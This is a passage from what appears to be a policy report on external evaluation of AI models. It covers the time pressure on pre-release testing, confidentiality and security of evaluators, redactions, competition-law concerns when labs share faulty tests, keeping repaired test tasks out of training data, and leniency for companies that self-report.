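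Time is a harder constraint before release. Irregular's usual 48 to 72 hours is too short to adapt a scaffold and read the transcripts carefully, especially since a round generally covers at least two models. A re-test after release has no launch deadline, so developers could contract for a longer second round and have suppliers preserve the test environment for it. Irregular also plans to agree on and document each exercise's set-up with its customers, which would save time when someone has to repeat it. If the first round was rushed, the developer should use a wider safety margin until the second is complete.

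Confidentiality can prevent an outside evaluator from seeing the evidence, or readers from seeing the evaluator's reasons. Companies have real secrets to protect, and each evaluator who holds them is another target for thieves. METR disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's own machines, as the embedded teams do. Irregular wants organisations to agree in advance on how to share transcripts when an incident involves several of them.

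Redactions are harder to solve, because a company can always argue that a detail would help its rivals. One remedy is for A to disclose which tasks, settings and scaffold changed the score, since B doesn't need to know how A trained its model. If even that is too sensitive, a regulator could read the full version and publish whether it supports the conclusion.

Competition law may also make labs cautious. Rivals aren't allowed to coordinate prices or output, and an agreement between labs to withdraw their models together could look like an agreement to restrict supply. Labs can lower this risk by exchanging only technical facts about the test, preferably through an independent body, and deciding separately what to do about their own products. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats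 was unlikely to raise competition concerns. A similar statement about sharing information on faulty AI tests would give labs' lawyers something to rely on.

If a lab shares a corrected test, the answers may end up in the next models' training data. Lab A can avoid this by publishing the scaffold and a description of the fault while keeping the repaired tasks private. Lab B can then try the scaffold on its own unpublished tasks. When labs need to use the same tasks, a supplier or government institute can hold them and run each lab's model itself. It should also keep a reserve of tasks that no lab has seen, so that a much lower score on the reserve would reveal a leak.

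A lab or supplier that reports its own mistake risks fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Regulators can be more lenient with those that report promptly, as aviation regulators are. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes legal protection for outside testers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Anonymous reports would help employees who fear for their jobs, but only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accept them. Leniency could also protect careless companies, so regulators might limit it to those that report quickly and preserve their records. A company that had deleted its transcripts would not qualify, and it would also be unable to re-test.
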